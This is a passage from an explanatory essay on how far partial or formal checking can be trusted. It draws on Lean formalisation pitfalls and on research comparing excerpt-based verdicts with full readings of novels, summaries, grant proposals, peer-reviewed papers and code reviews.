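Translating the proof exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typos, wrong entries in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that the classification depends on. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by a different route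 in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

The flaw had been in print for 40 years. The result that mathematicians trusted was correct, but one of the reasons for it was wrong. A random sample of 1% of the classification's 15,000 pages would probably have missed the faulty passage.

### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean's kernel can check that a proof proves the theorem as written in Lean, but not that this is the theorem the writer meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Nobody could have proved this version, so trying to prove it would have revealed the mistake.

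Other mistakes leave the proof valid. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library that defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime number greater than 3. A proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6 would be correct. But a reader who assumed "IsPrime" had its usual meaning would think the result held for all primes, although it is false for 2 and 3.

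How much a person has to read depends on the theorem. Guu points out that the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers and basic arithmetic, so a mathematician can inspect it quickly, even though Anthropic's proof runs to 13 million lines, according to Xena. The moonshine conjecture connects the largest sporadic group with a function from number theory. Its formal statement takes only three lines, but its symbols are defined in two large libraries built by different teams.

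The classification of finite simple groups is also hard to inspect. The meaning of Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. At 50 lines to a page, that is 112 pages, which would take nearly four hours to read at the official's pace, and checking formal definitions is much slower than reading a report. According to the Xena post, the existence of the proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, and its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would have been false and Axiom could not have proved it. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because extra groups on the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

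Sometimes the formal statement is a smaller result than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of about 290 theorems that came with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the software had checked the main result.

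In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 197 examples from 18 Lean projects and judged that 110 of them did not match the mathematics they were meant to express. The researchers searched project histories for suspected mistakes, so this proportion can't be taken as the error rate for formal statements in general. In one example, an overly strict condition forced the random changes in the theorem to be zero, so the proof was valid but covered only the case in which nothing changes.

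Software can narrow down what a person needs to inspect. Qiu and colleagues cite a tool that reduced the 227 linked items behind a theorem about Brownian motion to 14 for a person to check. AI models can also do some of the comparing, though the best one in *LeanReviewBench* judged only 82.7% of the examples correctly. Review also has to continue after the first release. Guu warns that a library update can change a definition while every proof still passes, so users depend on maintainers who understand the mathematics.

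Software developers face the same difficulty with tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the user has to check whether the tests capture what she wanted. They say this shifts mental effort without reducing it overall. Tests save more effort when a person has written them in advance and can reuse them for later versions.

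The official cannot ask for her report in Lean, but she can ask the author to link every figure to its calculation and every citation to the exact passage it relies on. A program could then redo the sums and compare the quotations with their sources, which would have exposed the fabricated court quotation in the Deloitte review. She would still have to judge whether a genuine passage supports the point it is cited for, because the Deloitte review also cited a real law article that did not support its point.

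## How closely verdicts on excerpts match verdicts on wholes

Most long documents can't be checked piece by piece, so readers still have to guess at the whole from a part. Researchers can test those guesses by having some people judge part of a work and others judge all of it, then comparing the verdicts. They seldom do, because full readings are expensive. The studies that come closest to such a test used Dutch novels, short summaries and research grant applications.

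### Fragments of eight Dutch novels

In a Dutch survey, about 14,000 people saw the titles and authors of 401 recent bestsellers and rated the ones they had read from 1 to 7 for how literary they were. Later, in *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) asked 48 people to rate a 250-word fragment from each of eight of these novels on the same scale. Each fragment came from the start of a chapter other than the first. The researchers left out the title and author and reduced the main characters' names to initials.

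| Novel | Genre | Average fragment rating | Rank by fragment | Rank by survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortier, *Godenslaap* | Literary | 5.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Durlacher, *De Held* | Literary | 4.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Dijkzeul, *Gouden Bergen* | Suspense | 4.7 | 3 | 7 |
| Den Tex, *Wachtwoord* | Suspense | 4.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Smit, *Vloed* | Literary | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Van der Heijden, *Tonio* | Literary | 4.3 | 5.5 | 2 |
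| Dorrestein, *De stiefmoeder* | Literary | 4.0 | 7 | 4 |
| Appel, *Van twee kanten* | Suspense | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. If d is the difference between a novel's two ranks and n is the number of novels,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences in rank add up to 42.5, which gives a rank correlation of 0.49. Placing *Vloed* ahead of *Tonio*, as the published ranking does, lowers it to 0.45. The fragment readers agreed with the survey about the best and worst of the eight novels but disagreed about much of the middle. With so few novels, the estimate is very rough, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

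Noise among the 48 readers explains little of the shortfall. Judging by the spread of their ratings, the averages have a reliability of about 0.9. Most readers' individual rankings also correlated above 0.4 with the survey. Averaging all 48 readers' ratings should have raised that correlation considerably but barely did, so the readers probably differed from the survey in similar ways.

The choice and length of the fragments may explain the mismatch. Survey readers put *Tonio* seventh out of 401 books, but its fragment only tied for fifth out of eight. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen chose the passages arbitrarily and warn that some may not represent the novels they come from. In the passage from *De stiefmoeder*, a woman thinks of herself as "Mrs Pacman". One reader cited that line as a reason for giving the fragment a 6, and another as a reason for giving it a 1. A 250-word fragment also can't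 show much of a plot. A reviewer had called the plot of *Gouden Bergen* predictable, which might explain why the fragment did so much better than the whole novel.

The survey is also an imperfect measure of how readers judge whole books, because its respondents knew who had written each one. Some explained a low rating with comments such as "It's a suspense novel", and respondents rated literary novels by women half a point lower on average than those by men. The gaps by genre and by author's gender were both narrower among the fragment readers. If survey respondents marked down a well-written thriller for being a thriller, those who read only one page of it may have judged the writing more fairly.

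All eight novels came from the top half of the survey, between 2nd and 184th place. The researchers left out the lowest-rated books because earlier work had shown that their genre was easy to recognise. Including them would probably have raised the correlation, since any method does better when the distinctions are easy. A literary agent sees the full range in unsolicited manuscripts, but has to make finer distinctions among those that look promising.

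### What software can predict from a passage

Software can predict the same survey ratings from the text alone. *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language* (van Cranenburgh and Bod, 2017) used a statistical model that was given sentences 1,000 to 2,000 of 369 novels, skipping the openings in case they were unusual. The model was tested only on authors who were not in its training data. Its predictions explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, a correlation of about 0.78. A later model, which van Cranenburgh and Koolen compared with their human readers, used just 1,000 words and explained 52%, a correlation of about 0.72.

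A thousand sentences of these novels can run from about 8,000 to 25,000 words, so the first model had many times as much text for a modest gain. The models also used different methods, so the extra text may not account for all of the gain. The models' predictions were closer to the survey than the human ratings were for six of the eight novels in the fragment experiment.

The models had learned from survey ratings of hundreds of other novels, which a person reading an unfamiliar manuscript has not. They could therefore use any feature of the text that correlated with high ratings, including signs of genre or of the author's gender. Average sentence length alone explained 16% of the variance in the ratings. A publisher could use such a model to guess which new novels the public will consider literary, but a long average sentence is little evidence that a book's ending works.

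Nine of the ten novels with the largest errors were highly literary books that the model underrated. It rated Jonathan Franzen's *Freedom*, Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending* and Haruki Murakami's *1Q84* about two points too low on the seven-point scale. Van Cranenburgh and Bod suggest that these novelists write in a plain style, with shorter sentences and more common words, whose quality is hard to detect from surface features of the text. Readers may also have valued something outside the passage, such as the story or the author's fame.

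### Half a summary compared with all of it

The Dutch readers saw one continuous passage. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) offers the closest comparison for random samples. It studied 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by people and the rest by language models of the time. The researchers split each summary into clauses, and three annotators marked every clause as supported or unsupported by the source. A summary's score was the share of its clauses marked as supported.

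Krishna and colleagues then kept a random half of the judgments, recalculated the scores and compared the two rankings using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across the two sets of summaries, the 95% interval for tau ran from 0.78 to 0.89, so the scores from half the judgments put roughly nine pairs in ten in the same order as the full scores.

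That sounds like strong support for reading half, but a good part of it is arithmetic. The half is contained in the whole, so the two scores would agree to some extent even if the half revealed nothing about the rest. Suppose all the summaries are equally good and their errors fall by pure chance. Call the total for the half that someone reads A and the total for the unread half B. The two are independent and have the same variance, v. The whole is A + B, with variance 2v, and its covariance with A is v. Therefore

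correlation of half with whole = v / √(v × 2v) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

For normally distributed scores, Kendall's tau is (2/π) × arcsin(r), where r is the Pearson correlation. A correlation of 0.71 therefore corresponds to a tau of 0.5. If a reader covers a share f of the work, the overlap alone produces a correlation of √f between the excerpt's score and the whole work's score.

| Share of the work read | Correlation from overlap alone | Kendall's tau from overlap alone |
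|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The starting point in this experiment was probably higher than 0.5. Each of the three annotators received a different random half of the clauses, so together they judged an average of seven clauses in eight. If the annotators had always agreed, the overlap alone would have produced a correlation of 0.87 and a tau of 0.67.

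The results are still better than that. A tau of 0.78 to 0.89 implies a correlation of about 0.77 to 0.94 between the judgments the researchers kept and those they discarded. Many of the discarded judgments were second opinions on clauses that someone else had already covered, so a lone reader should expect a lower correlation for text that nobody has read.

The official can count the overlap, since the pages she reads are part of the report. But with 30 pages out of 300, overlap alone produces a correlation of only 0.32, so she cannot apply a result from people who read half. On the other hand, the summaries averaged only 205 and 227 words, so half of one was about 100 words. Thirty random pages would give her thousands of words and a much steadier average.

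Two other features of the experiment limit what she can learn from it. The full score was an average of verdicts on clauses, and nobody separately judged whether the summary was coherent or covered the main points. Scores for whole news translations also closely followed the average of their sentence scores, but people had rated those documents separately. Judging half the clauses would also not have halved the work, because nearly all the annotators the researchers questioned thought they had to read the whole source first. The sources averaged over 3,000 words for the articles and 5,000 for the stories. In a related test, the first five clauses of a summary took a median of 116 seconds each when annotators had no hints about where to look, compared with 41 seconds for clauses overall.

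### Nine pages instead of a hundred

In 2013, applications for project grants from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council ran to about 100 pages, and panels of 12 scientists assessed them at week-long meetings. For *Using simplified peer review processes to fund research* (2015), Herbert, Graves and colleagues collected 72 of these applications from researchers they knew and had other scientists judge shortened versions before the funding results came out.

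Two panels of seven read the nine-page research plan and two pages on each chief investigator's track record. A panel would fund a proposal if at least half its members said "definitely fund". Separately, pairs of scientists, each working alone, read only the plan with its synopsis and references. A pair would fund a proposal only if both said "definitely fund".

The seven-person panels reached the same decision as the full process on 72% of the proposals, and the pairs did so on 74%. Herbert and colleagues consider this reasonable agreement, just under the 75% that researchers in an earlier survey called acceptable. They estimate that the simpler methods would save A$2.1 million to A$4.9 million a year in reviewing costs.

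The percentages are much less impressive given that the full process funded only 15 of the 72 proposals. A reviewer who rejected every proposal without reading it would have agreed with the full process 79% of the time.

| | Seven-person panels | Pairs of readers | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose, of the 15 proposals that won funding | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Chose, of the 57 that did not | 11 | 5 | 0 |
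| Overall agreement with the full process | 72% | 74% | 79% |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | 0.20 | about 0 | 0 |

*Kappa* is 0 when two sets of decisions agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The panels did a little better than chance, but the pairs did not. Choosing 17 proposals at random would have picked three or four of the winners, and the panels picked six.

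The 75% threshold came from a different question. The survey asked researchers to imagine that a panel funded 20 of 100 proposals, and to say how many of those 20 a second panel should also choose. 75% means 15 of the 20. By that standard, the seven-person panels scored 40% and the pairs 7%.

The seven-person panels rejected 81% of the proposals that the full process rejected, only slightly more than the 76% they rejected overall. These data give little support to Herbert and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers agree more about what to reject because serious flaws are easier to recognise than excellence.

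Even so, the short version may not explain the disagreement, because grant panels also disagree with each other when they have all read the full proposals. Herbert and colleagues cite repeat reviews in the United States, Canada and Finland in which two panels or agencies made the same decision 65% to 76% of the time. The Australian figures fall within that range. But raw percentages depend heavily on the share of proposals funded. If two panels each funded half of the proposals, 72% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.44, more than twice that of the seven-person panels. A fairer test would have had a second full panel review the same 72 applications.

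The nine pages were also the most important part of the application. The panels skipped sections such as budgets, other funding and the investigators' workloads. An official who starts at page 1 of a report may not find its most important pages there.

### A CV and one paragraph

A Dutch experiment compared verdicts on full proposals with verdicts on summaries. In 2018 the Dutch Research Council was choosing early-career researchers in the social sciences and humanities for awards of €800,000. Alongside the regular panels, it recruited 41 "shadow" panellists whose scores would not affect the outcome. All of them received each applicant's CV, but 20 also received the full proposal and the other 21 a one-paragraph summary.

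*Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) measured how often shadow and regular panellists preferred the same application from a pair. Shadow panellists given the full proposal agreed with regular panellists 58.9% of the time, and those given only the summary agreed 55.2% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The scores from shadow panellists given only the summary were marginally closer to regular panellists' scores for the same application. Simsek and colleagues conclude that a funder could make a similar first selection without the full proposals.

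Tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement. The shadow panellists' agreement was 8.9 points above that when they read the full proposal and 5.2 points above it when they read one paragraph. Leaving out the rest of the text may therefore have removed two-fifths of an already small advantage over chance. Judging from the p-value, the true effect of reading the full proposal instead of one paragraph could be anywhere from about −5 to +13 points, so the experiment cannot show whether the rest of the text is useless or fairly useful.

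The scores for separate parts of the application suggest why the text made so little difference:

| What the panellists scored | Agreement when both read the full proposal | Agreement when one read only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| The proposed research | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Usefulness to society | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Overall | 58.9% | 55.2% |

Two panellists who had both read the same two full proposals agreed on which described the better research only 53.4% of the time. An excerpt could not have predicted a panellist's verdict well, because even another panellist's full reading hardly predicted it. The agreement came largely from the CV, which everyone had, so the result is better evidence of how panels use CVs than of whether a paragraph can stand in for a proposal.

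The Australian figures fit this reading. The seven-person panels, which saw track records, picked six of the 15 winners, while the pairs, which did not, picked one. The pairs also had fewer members and a stricter rule, so the track records may not explain the difference. Simsek and colleagues raise another possibility, that researchers with strong CVs also write strong proposals. The proposal text would then add little information beyond the CV, even if panels judged it well.

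An AI-written report has no author whose CV the official can check, but she may know how the same system's earlier reports turned out. If she relies on that record, her verdicts on 30 pages and on all 300 could agree closely even if what she read had little influence on either.

### Two-page proposals

The Big Pitch, a trial at the US National Science Foundation, removed the CV along with most of the text and got a very different result. Reviewers of anonymous two-page proposals chose a largely different set of projects from reviewers of the standard 15-page versions. Yarkoni (2012), in *Big Pitch or Big Lottery?*, gives two possible explanations. The short form may have drawn attention to the ideas instead of to reputations and small details of method. Or two pages may be too few to tell a good proposal from a very good one, so the reviewers chose more or less at random.

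The trial could not settle the matter because it changed length and anonymity at the same time, which *Does NSF know how to design an experiment?* describes as baffling. Yarkoni suggested having two panels rate the same two-page proposals. If they disagreed with each other as much as with the panel that read the 15-page proposals, ratings of the short form would be essentially random.

Evidence from Norway makes the lottery explanation less likely, at least for a first selection. The Dam Foundation, which funds health research, asked for ten-page proposals until 2020, when it began asking for two pages first and ten pages only from applicants who passed. Seeber and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed less about the two-page proposals than about the ten-page ones. Seeber offers several explanations, including fatigue from reading long proposals and a cut in the number of criteria from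 nine to four. Reviewers may also have avoided extreme scores when they had little information, which would increase agreement without improving accuracy.

Of 668 short proposals, 184 reached the second stage. Their scores stayed high when reviewers read the long versions, but their order changed. Reviewers could apparently identify a group of good proposals from two pages, but not tell which was best. Nobody read long versions of the other 484, so the number of good projects among them is unknown, as it is for the manuscripts that literary agents turn down.

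### Short fiction by people and by AI

Many recent comparisons of human and AI writing use excerpts or very short stories. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is one of the more careful. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers with the same training as the writers, and 516 college graduates, compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which.

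When the models worked from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained GPT-4o further on individual authors' complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages for quality, with estimated probabilities of 58% among the trained readers and 70% among the general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal among 28 expert judges, who favoured human writing in 82.7% of cases before the AI's extra training and AI writing in 62% afterwards.

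Chakrabarty and colleagues give two reasons for using short passages. The first is that models could not yet sustain a long narrative, although the researchers expected this to change soon. The second is that a passage of this length isolates the voice, style and quality that a writer has to sustain across a longer work. That makes it a fair test of Lukeman's claim about technique. But someone judging a novel needs to know whether the writer does sustain all three, which 450 words cannot show. The researchers acknowledge that turning the output into a publishable novel would take further human effort, which their cost estimates leave out.

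Their readers also show how much a verdict on an excerpt depends on who gives it. Among the trained readers, agreement about quality had a kappa of 0.41 before the extra training and 0.67 after it. Among the general readers it was 0.08 and 0.12. A large group of general readers can still have a clear average preference, but one reader's verdict would be a poor predictor of another's on the same page.

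Other researchers have used complete stories, mostly short ones:

- Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 people judge six short stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Readers rated the three ChatGPT stories higher than the three human ones, but gave any story a higher rating if they believed a person had written it.
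- Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 readers two stories by ChatGPT and one by Alberto Moravia. The AI stories came out slightly ahead.
- Appel, Malecki and colleagues had 380 people read stories from a pool of 200, half by ChatGPT and half by students. Readers found the two kinds equally entertaining but became less absorbed in the AI stories.

The third design is the strongest in the number of stories it uses. The Villanova study's 1,682 readers give precise ratings of six stories, but three AI stories and three human ones are a small sample for judging AI and human fiction in general. A pool of 200 makes it much less likely that a few unusually good or bad stories decided the result, although its human writers were students, who are easier to outdo than Moravia.

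None of these researchers asked people to judge both an excerpt and the complete story it came from, so their results cannot show how well one verdict predicts the other. The studies also used different models, human writers and readers, so AI doing well in both passages and whole stories is not evidence that the two kinds of verdict match. A short story also demands far less planning than a novel, and *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which analyses why readers disagree about AI fiction, warns that findings from short stories may not apply to long ones.

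Longer works get fewer full readings. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people scored 15 complete stories from three AI methods. The best method beat the worst by about four points out of 100, while two readers of the same story differed by an average of 7.5 points on its plot. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) used stories of up to 100 pages, but AI judges scored them. The researchers checked a sample of those judgments by reading the relevant part of the story and deciding whether it justified what the AI judge had written. This check can catch a bad criticism of one chapter, but it is less likely to reveal a contradiction that the judge didn't mention.

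### Few chances to find a serious flaw

Almost all of these comparisons are about a work's overall quality or which of two works is better. As with the official's ten reports, verdicts on excerpts can closely match verdicts on wholes even when the excerpt readers miss a disastrous fault, and the researchers seldom deliberately included works with such a fault.

Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and one of them is invented. Someone who checks a random half has an even chance of missing it. If she does, she scores the summary 100% instead of 95%, which leaves its place in a ranking almost unchanged. Three annotators who each check an independently chosen half would all miss the clause one time in eight. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may not work well for summaries with very few errors. They did not consider this a problem in 2023 because the systems they tested made so many,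 but it matters more for systems that get nearly everything right.

In the grant studies, a serious flaw could lie outside the part that reviewers saw. A scientist reading nine pages of an Australian application could judge the research plan but would not have known that another funder was already paying for the work. No one established which applications had such flaws, so when reviewers of the short form disagreed with the full panel, they may have missed a flaw, the panel may have seen one that wasn't there, or the two groups may have had different tastes.

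Measuring how well readers detect faults requires works with known faults. Krishna and colleagues made a small set by changing a name or reversing the meaning in 50 clauses of human-written summaries and mixing them with 50 unaltered clauses. Annotators were told which clause to check and had the source story in front of them, but were given no other hints. They still misjudged 7% of the clauses.

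## How much full readers miss, and how often they disagree

The annotators who misjudged 7% of the clauses knew which clause to check, but someone reading a whole report has to find the faults before judging them. Studies that compare readers of excerpts with readers of the whole text treat the full readers' verdict as correct. This makes sense only if full readers find most of the serious faults and mostly agree with one another. Researchers have tested the first assumption by planting errors in papers and the second by sending the same papers to two separate committees.

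### Errors planted in medical papers

The best-known test of what full readers find took place at the BMJ, a British medical journal. Researchers there took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each. They split 607 of the journal's reviewers into three groups, which received a day of training, a self-taught training package or no training. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study.

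Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Training helped a little at first. The trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the second paper, against 2.13 for the untrained group, but most of the advantage had gone by the third. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

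The reviewers' scores also varied more than chance alone would produce. If every reviewer had a 29% chance of catching each error, independent of the others, scores on the first paper would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on* reports 1.9, so some reviewers were probably more skilled than others or tried harder.

These figures count the errors that reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may notice more than they report. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, described a similar test in which 300 reviewers received a paper with eight planted errors and none spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had been one of the reviewers. She had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the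 editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. She was sure that many others had also chosen to "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline". She would have scored three out of eight on a count of errors, although her verdict was correct.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) accept in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, their first report on the 607 reviewers, that some may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper. That can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who did. In each paper, under 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported the most frequently detected error, a biased method of randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who did. Some of that gap arises because a reviewer who misses a fatal error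 is less likely to recommend rejection. The true catch rate was probably above 30%, but far below 100%.

Reviewers were better at reaching the right verdict than at listing the reasons for it. Schroter and colleagues considered the papers bad enough to reject. Of the reviewers who went on to review another paper, 70% recommended rejecting the first one, as did 58% of those who dropped out. A reviewer who catches each major error independently with a probability of 29% has a 95% chance of catching at least one if the paper has nine, but only a 29% chance if it has one. A report that is sound except for one invented court judgment is like the paper with one error, and reading all of it gives much less protection than the BMJ rejection rates suggest.

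Full readers can miss contradictions too. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures of one published trial for results that could not both be true. Together they found 39 discrepancies, all of which had remained in the published report.

### Two committees for the same paper

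NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how often full readers disagree. In 2021 its programme chairs duplicated a random 10% of submissions and gave each copy to a separate committee. Each committee had its own reviewers and an area chair, who weighed the reviews and recommended a decision. The committees did not know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results with those of a smaller 2014 experiment.

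| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have changed if the conference had run its process again. The 2021 figures give a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.34. The Australian panels that read nine pages of each grant application reached 0.20 against the full process. That is a poor score if full readers agree perfectly, but a more respectable one if they only agree at 0.34 among themselves. (Grant panels and conference committees may differ, so this is a rough comparison.)

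Some of the disagreement was mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and if those borderline cases count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues' *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* reports that the programme chairs asked the people in charge of the 203 disputed papers what had happened, and heard back about 99 of them. In 48% of the responses the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement, in 45% the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7% the respondent thought the other committee was right. In some cases the committees disagreed because one had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

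The two committees agreed even less about which papers were the best. One recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for the conference's more prestigious presentation slots and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), in which the 2014 chairs revisited their own data, traces the inconsistency to the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments. More careful reading would not remove this kind of disagreement, because two reviewers can notice the same limitation and disagree about how much it matters.

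Disagreement has probably not changed much since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend. The method slightly underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

A committee also has an advantage over the official, who reads alone. In 2021 the average initial scores of the two committees had a correlation of 0.575. Each average usually came from four reviewers, according to Huang, so the scores of two individual reviewers would have a correlation of only about 0.25. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) measured agreement between individual reviewers more directly, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer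 scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time, close to the 58.9% among Dutch grant panellists who had read full proposals.

Even if a reader could learn from ten pages exactly what score all qualified reviewers would give a paper on average, her verdict would not match full readers' scores closely. By the formula for noisy ratings, it would correlate only about 0.76 (the square root of 0.575) with the score of one committee, and about 0.5 with the score of one full reader. A correlation of 0.5 between verdicts on excerpts and the verdicts of single full readers might therefore be evidence of an excellent excerpt.

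### What each extra reader notices

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, compared the reviewers' criticisms and praise rather than their scores. They used a language model to split 2,319 reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into separate claims and match those that made the same point. A paper's reviewers, typically seven or eight across both committees, together raised 27 distinct issues, and 81% of issues were each raised by only one reviewer.

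| Reviewers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the paper's issues they raised | 20% | 35% | 48% | 60% | 72% | 83% |

The later figures partly follow from how the full set is defined, since it contains only the issues these same reviewers mentioned. Liu and colleagues estimate that if they kept adding similar reviewers, a typical paper would have about 90 issues, of which one reviewer raises about 6%. The 6% doesn't measure how often a reviewer catches serious flaws, because many issues are opinions, and a reviewer who doesn't mention a missing experiment may have noticed it and not cared.

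Full readers also report flaws that aren't there. Liu and colleagues had a model check claims against 101 of the papers, and it found text contradicting 18.2% of the claims that the paper alone could settle. Often a reviewer had complained that something was missing when the paper contained it. The model checked the final published versions, so the authors may have added some of the material in response to the review, which would make 18.2% too high. The model found contradictions for claims made by both committees about as often as for claims made by only one, so two readers who make the same criticism may both have misread the paper.

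### The last file gets less attention

A person who reads everything does not necessarily read it all equally well. Programmers reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) usually see its files listed in alphabetical order. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined comments on 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files nearer the end of the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the change, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

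Later files might need fewer comments, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review five short files, with one defect in the first and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half the participants. One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program continue into the wrong case when it calculated shipping costs.

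| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount error were 64% lower when it was in the last file than when it was in the first. For the missing break, the difference was small enough to be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, yet over 70% of them thought position had not affected whether they found each defect.

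The overall catch rates matter at least as much as the order. Each file had 44 to 63 lines, so the whole task was about five pages of code, but participants found each defect only about half the time, and 30 of the 106 found neither.

A follow-up published in September 2026 suggests that file order has little effect on how many bugs survive in practice. In *Does Order Matter*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) checked whether the next change to each of 756,814 files from 330,343 pull requests was a bug fix. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of files listed thirtieth. The correlation between position and later bugs was only about 0.02. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison also mixes a file's position with the size of its pull request.

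Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by looking for words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' descriptions of their changes. More than half of all files counted as buggy by this measure, which probably included many changes unrelated to missed defects. Such a crude measure could hide a larger effect of position. The study also found that each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment. At that rate, the odds would be about 60% lower with ten more files.

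Based on the experiment, the official may read page 290 less carefully than page 10 if she goes through all 300 pages in order. She could start with the chapter that matters most, or read the second half on a different day.

### How fast is too fast

The most quoted numbers on reading speed come from a study of code review at the networking company Cisco. Over ten months, 50 developers did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It says a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

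Smart Bear ran the analysis and sold the software Cisco used for the reviews, so it had an interest in showing that review works when done properly. The limits are also stricter than the developers' actual practice, which averaged 1,280 lines per review (3.2 million lines over 2,500 reviews).

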